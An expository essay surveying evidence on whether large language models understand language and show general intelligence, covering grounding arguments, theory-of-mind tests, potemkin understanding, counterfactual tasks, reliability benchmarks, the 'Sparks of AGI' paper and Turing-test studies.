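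Translating some sentences requires knowledge of the world. In French, the "it" in "I dropped the violin on the bowling ball and it broke" becomes "il" if the violin broke and "elle" if the ball did. Both are grammatical, so a translator has to know that violins are more fragile than bowling balls. But a system can learn this from text, because people write about broken violins, and LaMDA seems to have done so.

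Translating other sentences requires facts about a particular situation. Bengali has different words for a father's younger brother ("kaka") and a mother's brother ("mama"), so "my uncle is here" has no single correct translation. Someone who could see or question the family would know which word to use. With only the sentence, even a human translator who knows what "uncle" means would have to guess, just as an LLM would.

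Good translation therefore depends on relations between words, on general knowledge that text can supply, and occasionally on contact with the people and things under discussion. Even if PaLM's Bengali had been flawless, that would not have settled whether its words referred to anything. A sentence can be translated correctly even when it describes no possible situation. For example, anyone who knows both English and French can translate "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" into French.

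### Formal and functional competence

In 2023, Mitchell and Krakauer described two factions with strong intuitions about whether LLMs understand language. One held that LLMs truly understand language and can reason in a general way, though not yet as well as people. The other held that training on text had taught LLMs the form of language but not its meaning. On one version of this view, an LLM is a compressed store of human knowledge, more like a library than an intelligent agent, so we shouldn't expect it to understand what it stores.

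Mitchell and Krakauer reduce the disagreement to a few questions, some of which evidence can answer more fully than others. One is whether it is a category error to say that such systems understand anything, as the comparison to a library suggests. That depends mainly on what we mean by "understand". Another is whether LLMs form concepts like those people use, which experiments on their internal states and behaviour can investigate. If they don't, a further question is whether enormous numbers of correlations could serve the same purpose. Experiments can show whether they do, but people would still have to decide whether to call the result understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer are open to calling it a new, nonhuman kind of understanding. They expected it to suit problems that require vast amounts of recorded knowledge, and human understanding to suit problems with little data and clear causes.

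Mitchell and Krakauer also used Kyle Mahowald and colleagues' distinction between two kinds of linguistic competence. Formal competence is the ability to produce fluent, grammatical language, while functional competence is the ability to understand and use language in the real world. A system with only formal competence could write a grammatical recipe that would be dangerous to follow. Mitchell and Krakauer credited the LLMs of the time with extraordinary formal competence but thought these models lacked the concepts needed for humanlike functional competence. In October 2026, van Duijn and colleagues described LLMs' functional competence as real but uneven, and still tied to the statistics of the training text.

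The distinction lets a sceptic accept an LLM's fluency without accepting that it understands. It also makes the sceptic's position easier to refute, because people can test functional competence. Defenders of LLMs sometimes use the distinction too. Some linguists argued that LLMs lack basic principles of language because ChatGPT couldn't draw the correct tree diagram of a complicated sentence. Lupyan answered that a five-year-old can't draw one either, and that using language is what counts.

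*What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the human brain, and proposes that people understand language at two depths. A network of regions, mostly on the left side of the brain, recognises words, works out how they fit together and builds an approximate meaning from a lifetime of experience with language. It responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible sentence about walking a dog. Casto and colleagues conclude that this network understands language only shallowly. It captures how people talk about things, but doesn't check what they say against knowledge of the world.

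They argue that deep understanding requires the language network to pass information to other parts of the brain, which build models of minds, objects and places. For example, someone who reads that a man transferred wet glue from one piece of wood to another may picture him scraping it off with a knife or pressing the two pieces together. The sentence doesn't specify either method, so the reader must have added the method from knowledge of glue and wood.

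The best evidence comes from research on how people think about other people's minds. A brain region near the right ear responds strongly when people read about someone's beliefs, and much less when they read a logically similar story about a physical representation, such as a photograph. It also responds to silent films that require viewers to think about the characters' beliefs, so it isn't specialised for language. The evidence for most other regions is weaker, and some studies have found no such overlap. Activity in a region doesn't prove that the reader understood, since someone could try to picture a scene and fail.

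Casto and colleagues say the clearest examples of systems with only shallow understanding are early LLMs such as GPT-2. They don't extend this to all LLMs, because some larger models trained only on text seem to have developed separate parts for language and for other kinds of thinking, much as the brain has. The proposal also helps with the question about translation, because brain activity in the language network is similar for a sentence and its translation. A representation can therefore be common to several languages and still be shallow. The concepts that Haiku shares between English, French and Chinese might be of this kind. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that Haiku connects them to a model of the situation as well as to the right words.

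### What images and actions change

Many of the most powerful LLMs now process images and sound as well as text, so the question of what text alone can teach is becoming less relevant to actual products. An octopus that has studied millions of labelled photographs can pick out the coconut, so the argument from form alone no longer applies to it. Harnad's requirement that symbols be connected to perception is also at least partly met.

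Adding a camera gives people who found Searle's argument convincing little reason to change their minds. Searle considered a robot with a camera in 1980 and answered that the camera would only send more symbols into the room. The person inside would process them by the rules without knowing that they came from a picture.

Images also don't guarantee that a model will connect words to what the images show. van Duijn and colleagues report that models with vision have had trouble with basic relations such as "left of" and "under", and that many such problems persist. GPT-3 had handled some direction words from text alone, so the form of the information may matter less than what a model learns to do with it.

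Acting gives an LLM a different kind of contact with the world. When an LLM that can operate a computer deletes a file and then fails to open it, it receives feedback from the world on its use of the word "delete". This comes close to what sceptics had asked for. However, the feedback usually arrives as text in the prompt, and it changes the model's weights only if developers later train on it. The model also risks nothing, whereas a person who misunderstands "hot" may get burned. According to van Duijn and colleagues, nobody has yet tested whether acting in this way changes a model's internal concepts. Researchers could do so by comparing a model before and after training on its own actions, which would provide direct evidence on whether grounding improves understanding.

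### A divided field

In a 2022 survey, Michael and colleagues asked researchers whether some text-only model could understand language, given enough data and computing power. A respondent could therefore agree and still think that no existing model understood anything. The researchers split almost evenly, with 51% agreeing. They expected this disagreement, guessing on average that 49% of their colleagues would agree.

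Among respondents in the United States, 61% agreed that a text-only model could understand, compared with 31% in Europe. Men agreed more often than women, by 58% to 37%. Americans made up 58% of the sample but only about 35% of the members of the field's main professional association. Weighting their answers to match that smaller share lowers overall agreement to about 46%. The even split is therefore approximate, and it predates the release of ChatGPT. The later survey by Højer and colleagues asked about intelligence rather than understanding.

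Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and asked respondents to use the definition they thought best, so some of the disagreement may have been about what the word means. In an example from Chen and colleagues, four scientists debate whether an AI system understands anxiety. One has looked at its internal states, another at its performance and a third at how it learned, while the fourth asks whether it has ever felt anxious. All four could be right about their own evidence and still disagree about whether the system understands anxiety.

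Keller and Eisenmann, who discuss the framework behind this example, think it is premature to dismiss the possibility that LLMs understand. Freeborn credits many deep learning systems with understanding but says it usually falls short of the scientific ideal, because their internal models don't correspond neatly to the symbols that describe the target, don't explicitly reduce it to something more basic, and do little to unify different phenomena. Someone who can catch a ball but has never heard of Newton has much the same shortcomings, yet most of us would still say they understand something about how balls move.

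## Controlled tests of understanding

Most people in that dispute accept that behaviour is some evidence of understanding. But an LLM's training data usually includes many versions of any well-known test, so the model may get a question right because it has been trained on a similar one. Researchers try to rule this out by changing a detail that alters the right answer but leaves nearly all the wording intact. A model that depends on the wording will then keep giving the old answer. Researchers can also keep the problem and replace the wording, as Khouja and colleagues did when they respelled linguistics puzzles, in which case the answer should stay the same.

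A model that answers the changed version wrongly may lack the concept. It may also have the concept but miss a fact that the new version depends on, misread a picture, or apply a sound method only some of the time. To find out which, researchers have to run another test, for example by stating the missing fact or asking the same question again.

People also need to take the changed version of a test, since it may be harder than the original. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 questions about images, adopts the principle that researchers should establish that people can solve a question independently of whether models fail it. Some of the best-known tests of LLMs relied instead on the researchers' own sense of what people would find easy.

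### Popcorn in a bag marked "chocolate"

Theory of mind is the ability to keep track of what other people believe, want and know. Psychologists usually test it with a story about a false belief. A character puts an object in a box and leaves the room, and someone else moves it to a cupboard. The child must then say where the character will look for it. Children begin to answer "in the box" at about the age of four, while younger ones tend to name the cupboard.

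The psychologist Michal Kosinski wanted false-belief tasks that could not have been in any model's training data. Keller and Eisenmann report that a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new ones. Each came in eight versions, some of which gave the character a true belief, and a model had to get all eight right to solve the task. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, according to *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026), about as many as six-year-olds do. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of better language skills.

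*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) reports a broader comparison of 1,907 people and several LLMs. Both people and models answered nearly all the false-belief questions correctly. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony, taking hints and explaining stories about lies and misunderstandings. Critics objected that the published stories were probably in its training data. The researchers had also written new stories, and GPT-4 did about as well on those, but they kept the plots of the old ones, so a model could still have relied on a familiar plot.

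In 2023, the cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman altered a standard story used to test theory of mind. In the original, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, believes the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that Sam believed the bag was full of chocolate. Ullman concluded that these models probably did not have theory of mind.

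*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) used 14 stories to look for the step at which the models went wrong. In a typical story, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", reads the label and is delighted. The model has to say whether Anna loves eating ice cream or jam. The researchers then spelled out one step of the reasoning at a time and gave each version of every story to the models 20 times.

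| What the story says | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| The container is see-through | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She also recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |
| She also visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |

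Guessing between two options would score 50%. A model that scores 20% is choosing the label most of the time rather than guessing, as one would expect if it were following the familiar story. Explaining what "transparent" means made no difference, so the word probably wasn't the problem. Stating that the character recognised the contents raised GPT-4's score to the level Kosinski had reported for ordinary containers. A sentence of the same length about recognising the label did little, so the added length doesn't explain the improvement.

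Keller and Eisenmann read this as a gap in the models' knowledge of the world, since a model that has learned only from text has never seen a transparent bag. That explains only part of the result, because the sentence that made the difference was about Anna's mind, and Pi and colleagues point out that knowing people recognise what they look at is arguably part of theory of mind. That sentence also gives away most of the answer. GPT-4 could work out what Anna wanted once it was told what she knew, but it often failed to work out what she knew from what was in front of her. This limits its understanding of people, but more narrowly than having no concept of belief would.

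Strachan and colleagues gave altered false-belief stories to 757 people, who also failed on half of the alterations. According to Pi and colleagues, the transparent container was one of the alterations people found difficult. Perhaps they read quickly and followed the plot they knew, as GPT-4 seems to have done. Whatever the reason, a mistake that many adults make can't show that a model lacks an ability those adults have.

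Newer models mostly avoid mistakes about what a character believes. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models had to say how likely a character was to look in each of several containers. GPT-5 gave about 100% to the container that matched the character's belief in every condition, while GPT-4o gave it 43% in one condition and about 77% in others. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) used new stories based on Ullman's alterations, in case models had trained on the originals. GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and Grok 3 mini solved nearly all the stories about labels and containers.

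Claude did worse on these tests with its reasoning switched off. In one story, Jake packs toys into a shoe box, closes it, and writes "nike shoes" on it. Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained Nike shoes, because the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked why, Claude changed its answer and gave a good explanation, noting that Jake had written the label himself. The question may have hinted that something was wrong, but it contained nothing about Jake, so Claude could evidently solve the problem even though it had failed the first time.

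The models still failed on two kinds of story. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. The flower is apparently in plain view, so Adu should notice it on returning. Claude reasoned that this was a "classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues think the story is difficult because it requires picturing the room. Claude's words suggest that it recognised the plot and stopped checking the details. Both explanations could be true. GPT-5 got half marks on one kind of story and none on the other. This is weak evidence because there were so few stories, and given Strachan and colleagues' result, it would help to know how many people notice that the flower is in plain view.

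### Curtains, mouldy crisps and a film festival

Strachan and colleagues found one test on which GPT-4 did worse than people. In a typical story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The expected answer to whether Lisa knew the curtains were new is no, but GPT-4 tended to reply that the story didn't include enough information to tell. Only two of 349 answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were that the speaker had known.

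The researchers then asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 got every story right. It had been able to make the inference but had not committed to it, which the researchers attribute to training against making things up. GPT-4's first answer was arguably the more accurate one. Meta's Llama 2 did better than people on the original question, but largely because it tended to answer that the speaker didn't know. When a new set of stories implied that the speaker did know, it was no more likely to say so than when they implied nothing either way.

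Models can also correctly identify what a person believes and then fail to use it when predicting what that person will do. In an example from *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Mary takes a can of crisps to the supermarket cashier, not knowing that they are mouldy. Models correctly answer that she doesn't know, but often predict that she will report the mould instead of paying. Each answer might pass on a separate test, but together they suggest that the model lacks a single, consistent account of Mary.

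Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested for such an account by posing one problem in two settings. In the first, Jason stands next to a closed box, with a basket about 50 steps away. He has beliefs about which fruit each contains, and he likes or dislikes apples and oranges. He should cross the room only if he thinks the box holds nothing but fruit he dislikes. The second setting replaces the containers with two films, one starting in 5 minutes and the other in 90, and the types of fruit with action and romance. Every situation in one setting has a counterpart in the other.

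In both settings, GPT-4o's predictions fitted a model of human reasoning better than they fitted simpler rules, such as always choosing the nearer option, so it would have looked competent on an ordinary test. But its predictions about fruit only partly matched its predictions about films. Their correlation was 0.48, and it should be close to 1 if GPT-4o used a single method for both. The correlation was 0.78 when it inferred beliefs from actions, but only 0.18 when it inferred desires.

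The comparison assumes that waiting another 85 minutes is like walking 50 steps. Many people would disagree, and might sit through a romance they dislike to avoid the wait, so some of the mismatch could be reasonable. This objection can't easily explain the result for desires. But GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and it also gave erratic answers about containers when GPT-5 did not. It is an open question whether current models would give matching answers in both settings.

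### Concepts that models define but can't apply

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, extended this kind of test from beliefs to concepts in general. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of regular ways. For example, a student who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out all the usual misunderstandings. They call such a set a keystone.

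An interpretation f of a concept marks every possible example as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. If a person's f agrees with f* on the keystone S, it agrees everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if its f agrees with f* on S but differs from it somewhere else. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades built to look like prosperous settlements. If models can have potemkin understanding, passing an exam designed for people doesn't show that a model understands the subject.

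The keystone in the main experiment was a definition. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy, and got 94.2% of the definitions right. They then had to judge whether examples fit the concept, produce new examples, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. In a separate test, models judged whether their own examples fit. The table gives approximate error rates. The first three columns cover only concepts that the model had defined correctly.

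| | Classifying | Producing | Editing | Contradicting its own example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| All models tested | 28% | 40% | 40% | 11% |

The paper's own figures for the first and last columns are twice as large, because it scales them so that guessing scores 1. Its headline rate of 0.55 for classification therefore means models got a little over a quarter of the examples wrong.

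That is still a lot for concepts the models could define. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't rhyme. A person would presumably have fixed the mistake. The models' later answers were only modestly better when they first had to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept, so easily memorised definitions don't fully explain the problem.

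The study's weak point is its comparison with people. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they judged selected cases rather than measuring how often people make such errors. Some of the tasks were difficult. Behavioural scientists had to label the Reddit posts used for psychological biases, and economics PhD students wrote the examples for game theory. Many people can define the sunk cost fallacy but fail to spot it in a story. Rhyme raises another difficulty because it depends on sound, and a model that reads tokens has to infer how words sound from what people have written about them. An error may therefore come from missing information about pronunciation rather than a failure to understand rhyme.

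The premise that models go wrong in nonhuman ways also needs testing. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people's answers with those of several reasoning models on 160 problems about finding the best explanation. People got 82.5% right on the problems that R1 solved and 47.8% on those it failed. This is some evidence against the idea that models' errors are unrelated to human errors, although people and models can find the same questions hard without misunderstanding them in the same way.

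Mancoridis and colleagues also had models write new questions on subjects from MMLU, answer them, and grade the answers. Models misjudged their own answers about 31% of the time, which the researchers call a lower bound on potemkin understanding. The test doesn't fully justify that term, because a single mistake in grading could be a lapse. In the paper's example, Claude correctly says that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marks the answer wrong. OpenAI's o3-mini contradicted its own examples less than 2% of the time in the earlier test but misjudged about a third of its answers in this one, so the two tests can't both be measuring a general incoherence in its concepts.

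All these models date from early 2025 or earlier. R1 and o3-mini almost never contradicted their own examples, while OpenAI's o1-mini, an older reasoning model, did so about 8% of the time. Despite its consistency, R1 was no better overall than the others at applying concepts.

### Base 9 and a shuffled alphabet

Another way to distinguish a skill from memory is to change the rules of a familiar task. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, did this with eleven tasks, including arithmetic, chess and programming. In ordinary arithmetic, 35 + 46 is 81. In base 9, where the number after 8 is written 10, the sum is 82, because 5 + 6 makes one nine, which is carried, with two left over. Anyone who understands carrying can work this out, but training data contains far less base-9 arithmetic to memorize.

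GPT-4 was nearly perfect at adding two-digit numbers in base 10 and much worse in base 9. Models also did worse on the changed versions of the other tasks, though usually still better than chance. The researchers asked simple questions to check that the models had taken in the new rule, so misread instructions are a less likely explanation for the drop. The models therefore had some general method, but much of their success on the usual version came from practice with that version.

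People are also slower in base 9, and would make more mistakes if they had to answer at once. Most people who understood the rule would get the right answer if they had a pencil and enough time. Reasoning models can now work through a problem before answering, much as people do on paper. Results on the disguised language puzzles suggest that these models have closed some of the gap, at least on easy problems, where the disguise hurt their performance about as much as it hurt people's.

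A dispute over analogies concerned the same issue. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on most of their tests. Some of the tests used strings of letters. For example, if f g h changes to f g i, then p q r should change to p q s, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet.

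Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then gave people and GPT models similar problems with a shuffled alphabet, printed in the prompt. If part of that alphabet runs p k r d, for example, then p k r should change to p k d. People did nearly as well as before, but the models' accuracy fell sharply. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' ability was much less general than people's and probably relied on similar problems in the training data.

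Webb and colleagues replied that the new problems also test counting, which LLMs of the time were bad at. To solve them, a model has to find a letter's position in an arbitrary list and count from there. When GPT-4 could write and run code to do the counting, it solved the problems about as well as people and gave sensible explanations of its answers.

This is like telling GPT-4 that Anna recognises the ice cream, but it reveals less of the answer. The code found the letters, but GPT-4 still had to work out that the last one should move along by one. Webb and colleagues therefore explain the errors better. Lewis and Mitchell were still right that GPT-4 without help could not transfer the skill between alphabets as people did, and its earlier scores would have misled anyone who relied on them. Claude's later success with olympiad problems, which involve finding patterns in unfamiliar words,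 makes it hard to argue that LLMs can draw analogies only in the ordinary alphabet.

### Where concepts differ most

The experiments so far test for errors. Another approach is to compare concepts directly by asking people and models to rate the same words. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, published in 2025 by Qihui Xu and colleagues, compared ratings of about 4,400 words by models from OpenAI and Google, including PaLM, with ratings that people had given in earlier studies. These included how pleasant or exciting a thing is, how much people experience it by smell or touch, and how much they act on it with the hands or mouth.

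Models agreed with people most on features that have little to do with the body, less on the senses, and least on movement. One would expect this pattern if the models were missing information, since people write a great deal about whether flowers are pleasant and rather little about how to hold one. Models also trained on images were closer to people on features related to vision, which supports this explanation and suggests that at least part of the gap can be closed. These results are also relevant to the dispute about grounding, since text alone evidently taught these models a good deal about concepts, but more about some parts of them than others.

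Rating a concept isn't the same as using it, though. A model might misjudge how much people use their hands with a corkscrew and still give good instructions for opening a bottle. *CogGym* (2026) ran many published psychology experiments on more recent models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their judgements matched people's far less closely than the human ceiling would allow, largely because the models were too confident and varied less than people do. The two models tended to match or differ from people on the same experiments, so the mismatch isn't specific to one company's training. Such differences matter for humanlike understanding, but a different answer isn't always a worse one, so judging whether a model grasps the subject first requires knowing who was right.

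### Easy questions, sixteen times

By 2026, the leading models made few mistakes on elementary questions, and the more interesting issue was whether they got them right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy. One requires counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, and another requires naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

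The questions come in 136 families. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that each has an original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, chose originals that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four attempts, so the error rates are higher than they would be for easy questions picked at random.

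The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Under the strict measure, a model passes a family of four question variants only if it answers all four correctly on repeated attempts. The five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4%. The weakest model the researchers highlight passed 18.6% of the families, although it too could nearly always find a right answer given several tries.

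The strict measure would be hard for anyone. With four attempts at each of four questions, a model has to be right 16 times in a row. If it has a 97% chance each time, and its mistakes fall at random, it will pass

0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61%

of the families. So would a person who slipped on 3% of the questions. The leading models did much better than that, so their mistakes must be concentrated in certain families and not spread evenly as careless slips would be. Yet they could solve every family at least some of the time. The likeliest explanation is that some questions lie near the edge of what these models can do reliably.

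Most of those questions seem to involve visual perception, and errors in it made up 73% of the wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 31% of wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path and 23% from miscounting objects. This is partly because 58% of the questions include images. But extra reasoning also helped far less with images than with text, as one would expect if the model loses the relevant detail before it starts to reason. For example, a model that sees three steaming mugs where there are four will get the wrong answer even if it understands the concepts and arithmetic involved.

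Errors are harder to blame on perception alone when a question is about what a scene means. *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, a test from October 2026, asks whether a car will fit through a gap, what a person in a video intends, or who in a room has unspoken authority. People scored 93.1%, while the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, according to the Russian article *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026). The test's makers attribute 94% of the errors to vision and 5% to logic, because the models missed visual cues. Missing the gap between two parked cars is a failure to see, but a model that fails to notice everyone in a meeting glancing at one person before speaking may also lack social understanding, because a viewer has to know that such glances matter in order to notice them. Describing the glances in words and asking the question again would help to tell whether the model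 lacked that understanding or only missed the glances, much as Pi and colleagues did with Anna and the ice cream.

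## Breadth as evidence of general intelligence

Tests of understanding are designed to find gaps in what a model can do, whereas people who think that LLMs are already AGI, or close to it, usually point to how many different things a single model can do. Those things include using many languages, which is how Google's Bengali example came into the argument about AGI.

### A unicorn drawn in code

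In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper on an early version of GPT-4. They used a 1994 definition from a group of psychologists, who described intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complicated ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. The Microsoft team concluded that one could reasonably regard GPT-4 as an early and incomplete AGI.

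In Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), Bubeck explained why the team had not relied on standard benchmarks. They were too easy for GPT-4, which might also have been trained on the answers. The makers of BIG-bench had hidden a code in their files to reveal whether a model had been trained on them, and GPT-4 could reproduce it. Exams for people were unsuitable for a different reason. GPT-4 outscored every human user of a website that offers mock Amazon job interviews, but interviewers take for granted that a candidate will remember today's work tomorrow, and GPT-4 would not.

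The team therefore improvised questions that nobody was likely to have answered online. Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams in mathematical papers. The drawing was crude but had the essential parts of a unicorn, including the horn and the tail. Bubeck was sure that the web contained no unicorn drawn in TikZ, so he concluded that GPT-4 must have the concept of a unicorn. *A test of artificial intelligence*, a feature in Nature, quotes him calling the drawing "undeniable evidence" of reasoning.

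According to a New York Times report on the paper, reprinted in Khaleej Times, the researchers then deleted the code for the horn and asked GPT-4 to turn the drawing back into a unicorn, which it did. They also asked it how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and had it prove in rhyme that there are infinitely many primes and write a letter in Gandhi's voice supporting an electron for US president.

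These results are good evidence against copying. To restore the horn, GPT-4 had to work out from a list of shapes and coordinates which part of the animal was missing. However, the researchers chose the questions and judged the answers themselves, and a few striking successes don't show how often GPT-4 would fail on similar requests. The unicorn drawing also combined two subjects that are well covered on the web, so it shows that GPT-4 could connect things it had learned, but not how far it could go beyond them.

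Bubeck suggested that breadth and intelligence go together because the training data were so varied that a model could make sense of them all only by becoming intelligent. He described an experiment in which a network trained only on systems of linear equations with three variables could not solve systems with four or five, while a network trained on those equations and Wikipedia could. He thought the variety forced the second network to find more general principles.

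A more modest explanation is that the second network may have learned from Wikipedia to find and reuse earlier parts of a text, which also helps with a longer list of equations. Baherwani and colleagues found that a sudden improvement in their networks came from this kind of copying. Either way, varied training helped with a task unrelated to most of the data, which we would not expect if the network had learned a collection of separate skills.

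The team was open about GPT-4's limits, including its difficulty with planning. Bubeck's example was a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27, which equals 588, with a request to change one digit so that the total changes in a certain way. To make the total 615, for instance, one has to try several changes before answering, and will find that changing 21 × 27 to 22 × 27 adds the required 27. GPT-4 tended to pick a digit more or less at random and then justify its choice. It also invented facts, such as the wrong gate for the McDonald's at Seattle's airport, and it could not prove theorems that people had been unable to prove.

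Bubeck considered memory and learning GPT-4's most important gaps. It started every session with no memory of earlier ones, and nobody could easily teach it a lasting new concept. He therefore called it "agi" in lowercase, and said a version with memory and learning would justify the capitals. This is a substantial concession, because the definition his team had chosen includes learning quickly and from experience.

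Critics objected more to the method than to any single result. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told the newspaper that big companies were using the format of a research paper for publicity, and noted that the authors called their own approach subjective and informal. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Outsiders could not repeat the tests because the team had used a version of GPT-4 from before its safety training. Microsoft acknowledged that the public version was less powerful.

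The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out in Communications of the ACM that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the training data, so nobody could tell which tasks were new to GPT-4, even with access to the model. His colleague Ernest Davis added that OpenAI had begun to train on its users' experiments, so an original question might no longer be new to the model the second time someone asked it. GPT-4 may still have had the abilities described in the paper, but readers had to rely on Bubeck's confidence that the training data contained no unicorn for it to copy.

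### Five kinds of generality

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, dropped the word "incomplete". In this essay of October 2023, they compared the chatbots of the time to ENIAC, a computer from 1945 that was slow and unreliable by later standards but that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic one. LLMs, they argued, had become general in five ways:

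- They can discuss any topic that people have written about online.
- They perform many tasks, from summarising to customer support.
- They can handle several modalities, or types of data, such as text, images and sound.
- They converse in dozens of languages and translate between them, even between pairs of languages with no example translations in the training data.
- They can take on a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt.

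The last of these matters most to the argument. An LLM can attempt a task that nobody anticipated, provided that someone can describe it, whereas a narrow system performs the tasks its engineers had in mind. The essay's example is the "equiantonym", an invented word for a pair of opposites with the same number of letters, such as "push" and "pull". Agüera y Arcas and Norvig think this ability marks a real break between narrow and general systems, and they treat the remaining flaws as matters of degree. If a system passes a test but still seems unintelligent, they recommend improving the test rather than adding requirements about how the system works inside.

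Within weeks, Marcus and Davis replied in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023) that technology often turns out to have uses beyond its original purpose. Engineers designed graphics processors for video games, and people now use them to train neural networks and mine cryptocurrency. Physicists used the early web to share papers, and it later became a marketplace, but neither technology is generally intelligent.

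The comparison is a good answer to anyone who infers intelligence from usefulness alone. It is weaker against the point about new tasks, because a graphics processor needs a programmer to write new software for each purpose, while an LLM needs only a description of the task. The essay could have been stronger if it had argued only from new tasks and left out the number of topics and languages.

Their more serious complaint was about reliability. After consulting two of the people who popularised the term, Marcus had earlier defined AGI as flexible, general intelligence with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a person's. The LLMs of 2023 could not reliably count, multiply five-digit numbers, generalise about family relationships or avoid making things up. According to the reply, one of the two people Marcus had consulted, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, agreed that the essay lowered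 the standard for AGI.

Marcus and Davis also questioned the claim that LLMs had achieved the "most important parts" of AGI, because nobody knew what a complete AGI would require and so nobody could say which parts were most important. This objection seems right. But they also argued that if LLMs were AGI, people would use them for everything, instead of choosing other methods for robotics or game playing. That doesn't follow, since people are generally intelligent and still use calculators for long sums.

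### Three tiers of evidence

In a February 2026 comment in Nature, Chen and colleagues, who work in philosophy, linguistics and machine learning, argued that we should judge whether LLMs have general intelligence in the same way we judge one another. We infer general intelligence from what a person says and does, without looking inside their head. No single test is decisive, but the evidence adds up.

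Johnson, reporting for the University of California, describes the comment's three tiers of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, as in the Turing test. The expert tier includes gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. The comment credits leading LLMs with the first two tiers and argues that it would be unfair to demand the third of a machine, since few people ever reach it.

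The first tier is the easiest to check. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) had participants talk for five minutes with either a person or a program. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people and 22% for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

A year later, the same researchers reported a harder version of the test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). Each judge talked to a person and a program at the same time and had to decide which was human. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, judges chose it over the actual person 73% of the time. With the same instructions, Llama 3.1 was chosen about as often as the people it competed with.

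This was the first time any system had passed the standard three-party test, but the result is little evidence of intelligence. GPT-4o, which took part as a baseline without the persona, got 21%, no better than ELIZA's 23%, yet nobody thinks the two are about equally intelligent. The earlier study also found that judges relied more on style and social or emotional cues than on traditional signs of intelligence. The test is therefore a poor basis for a claim of AGI, though Chen and colleagues ask only that a system pass it on the way to something harder.

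Claude's gold-medal score at the linguistics olympiad is one result of the required kind at the expert tier. The objections to the comment are mostly about inferring general intelligence from such results.

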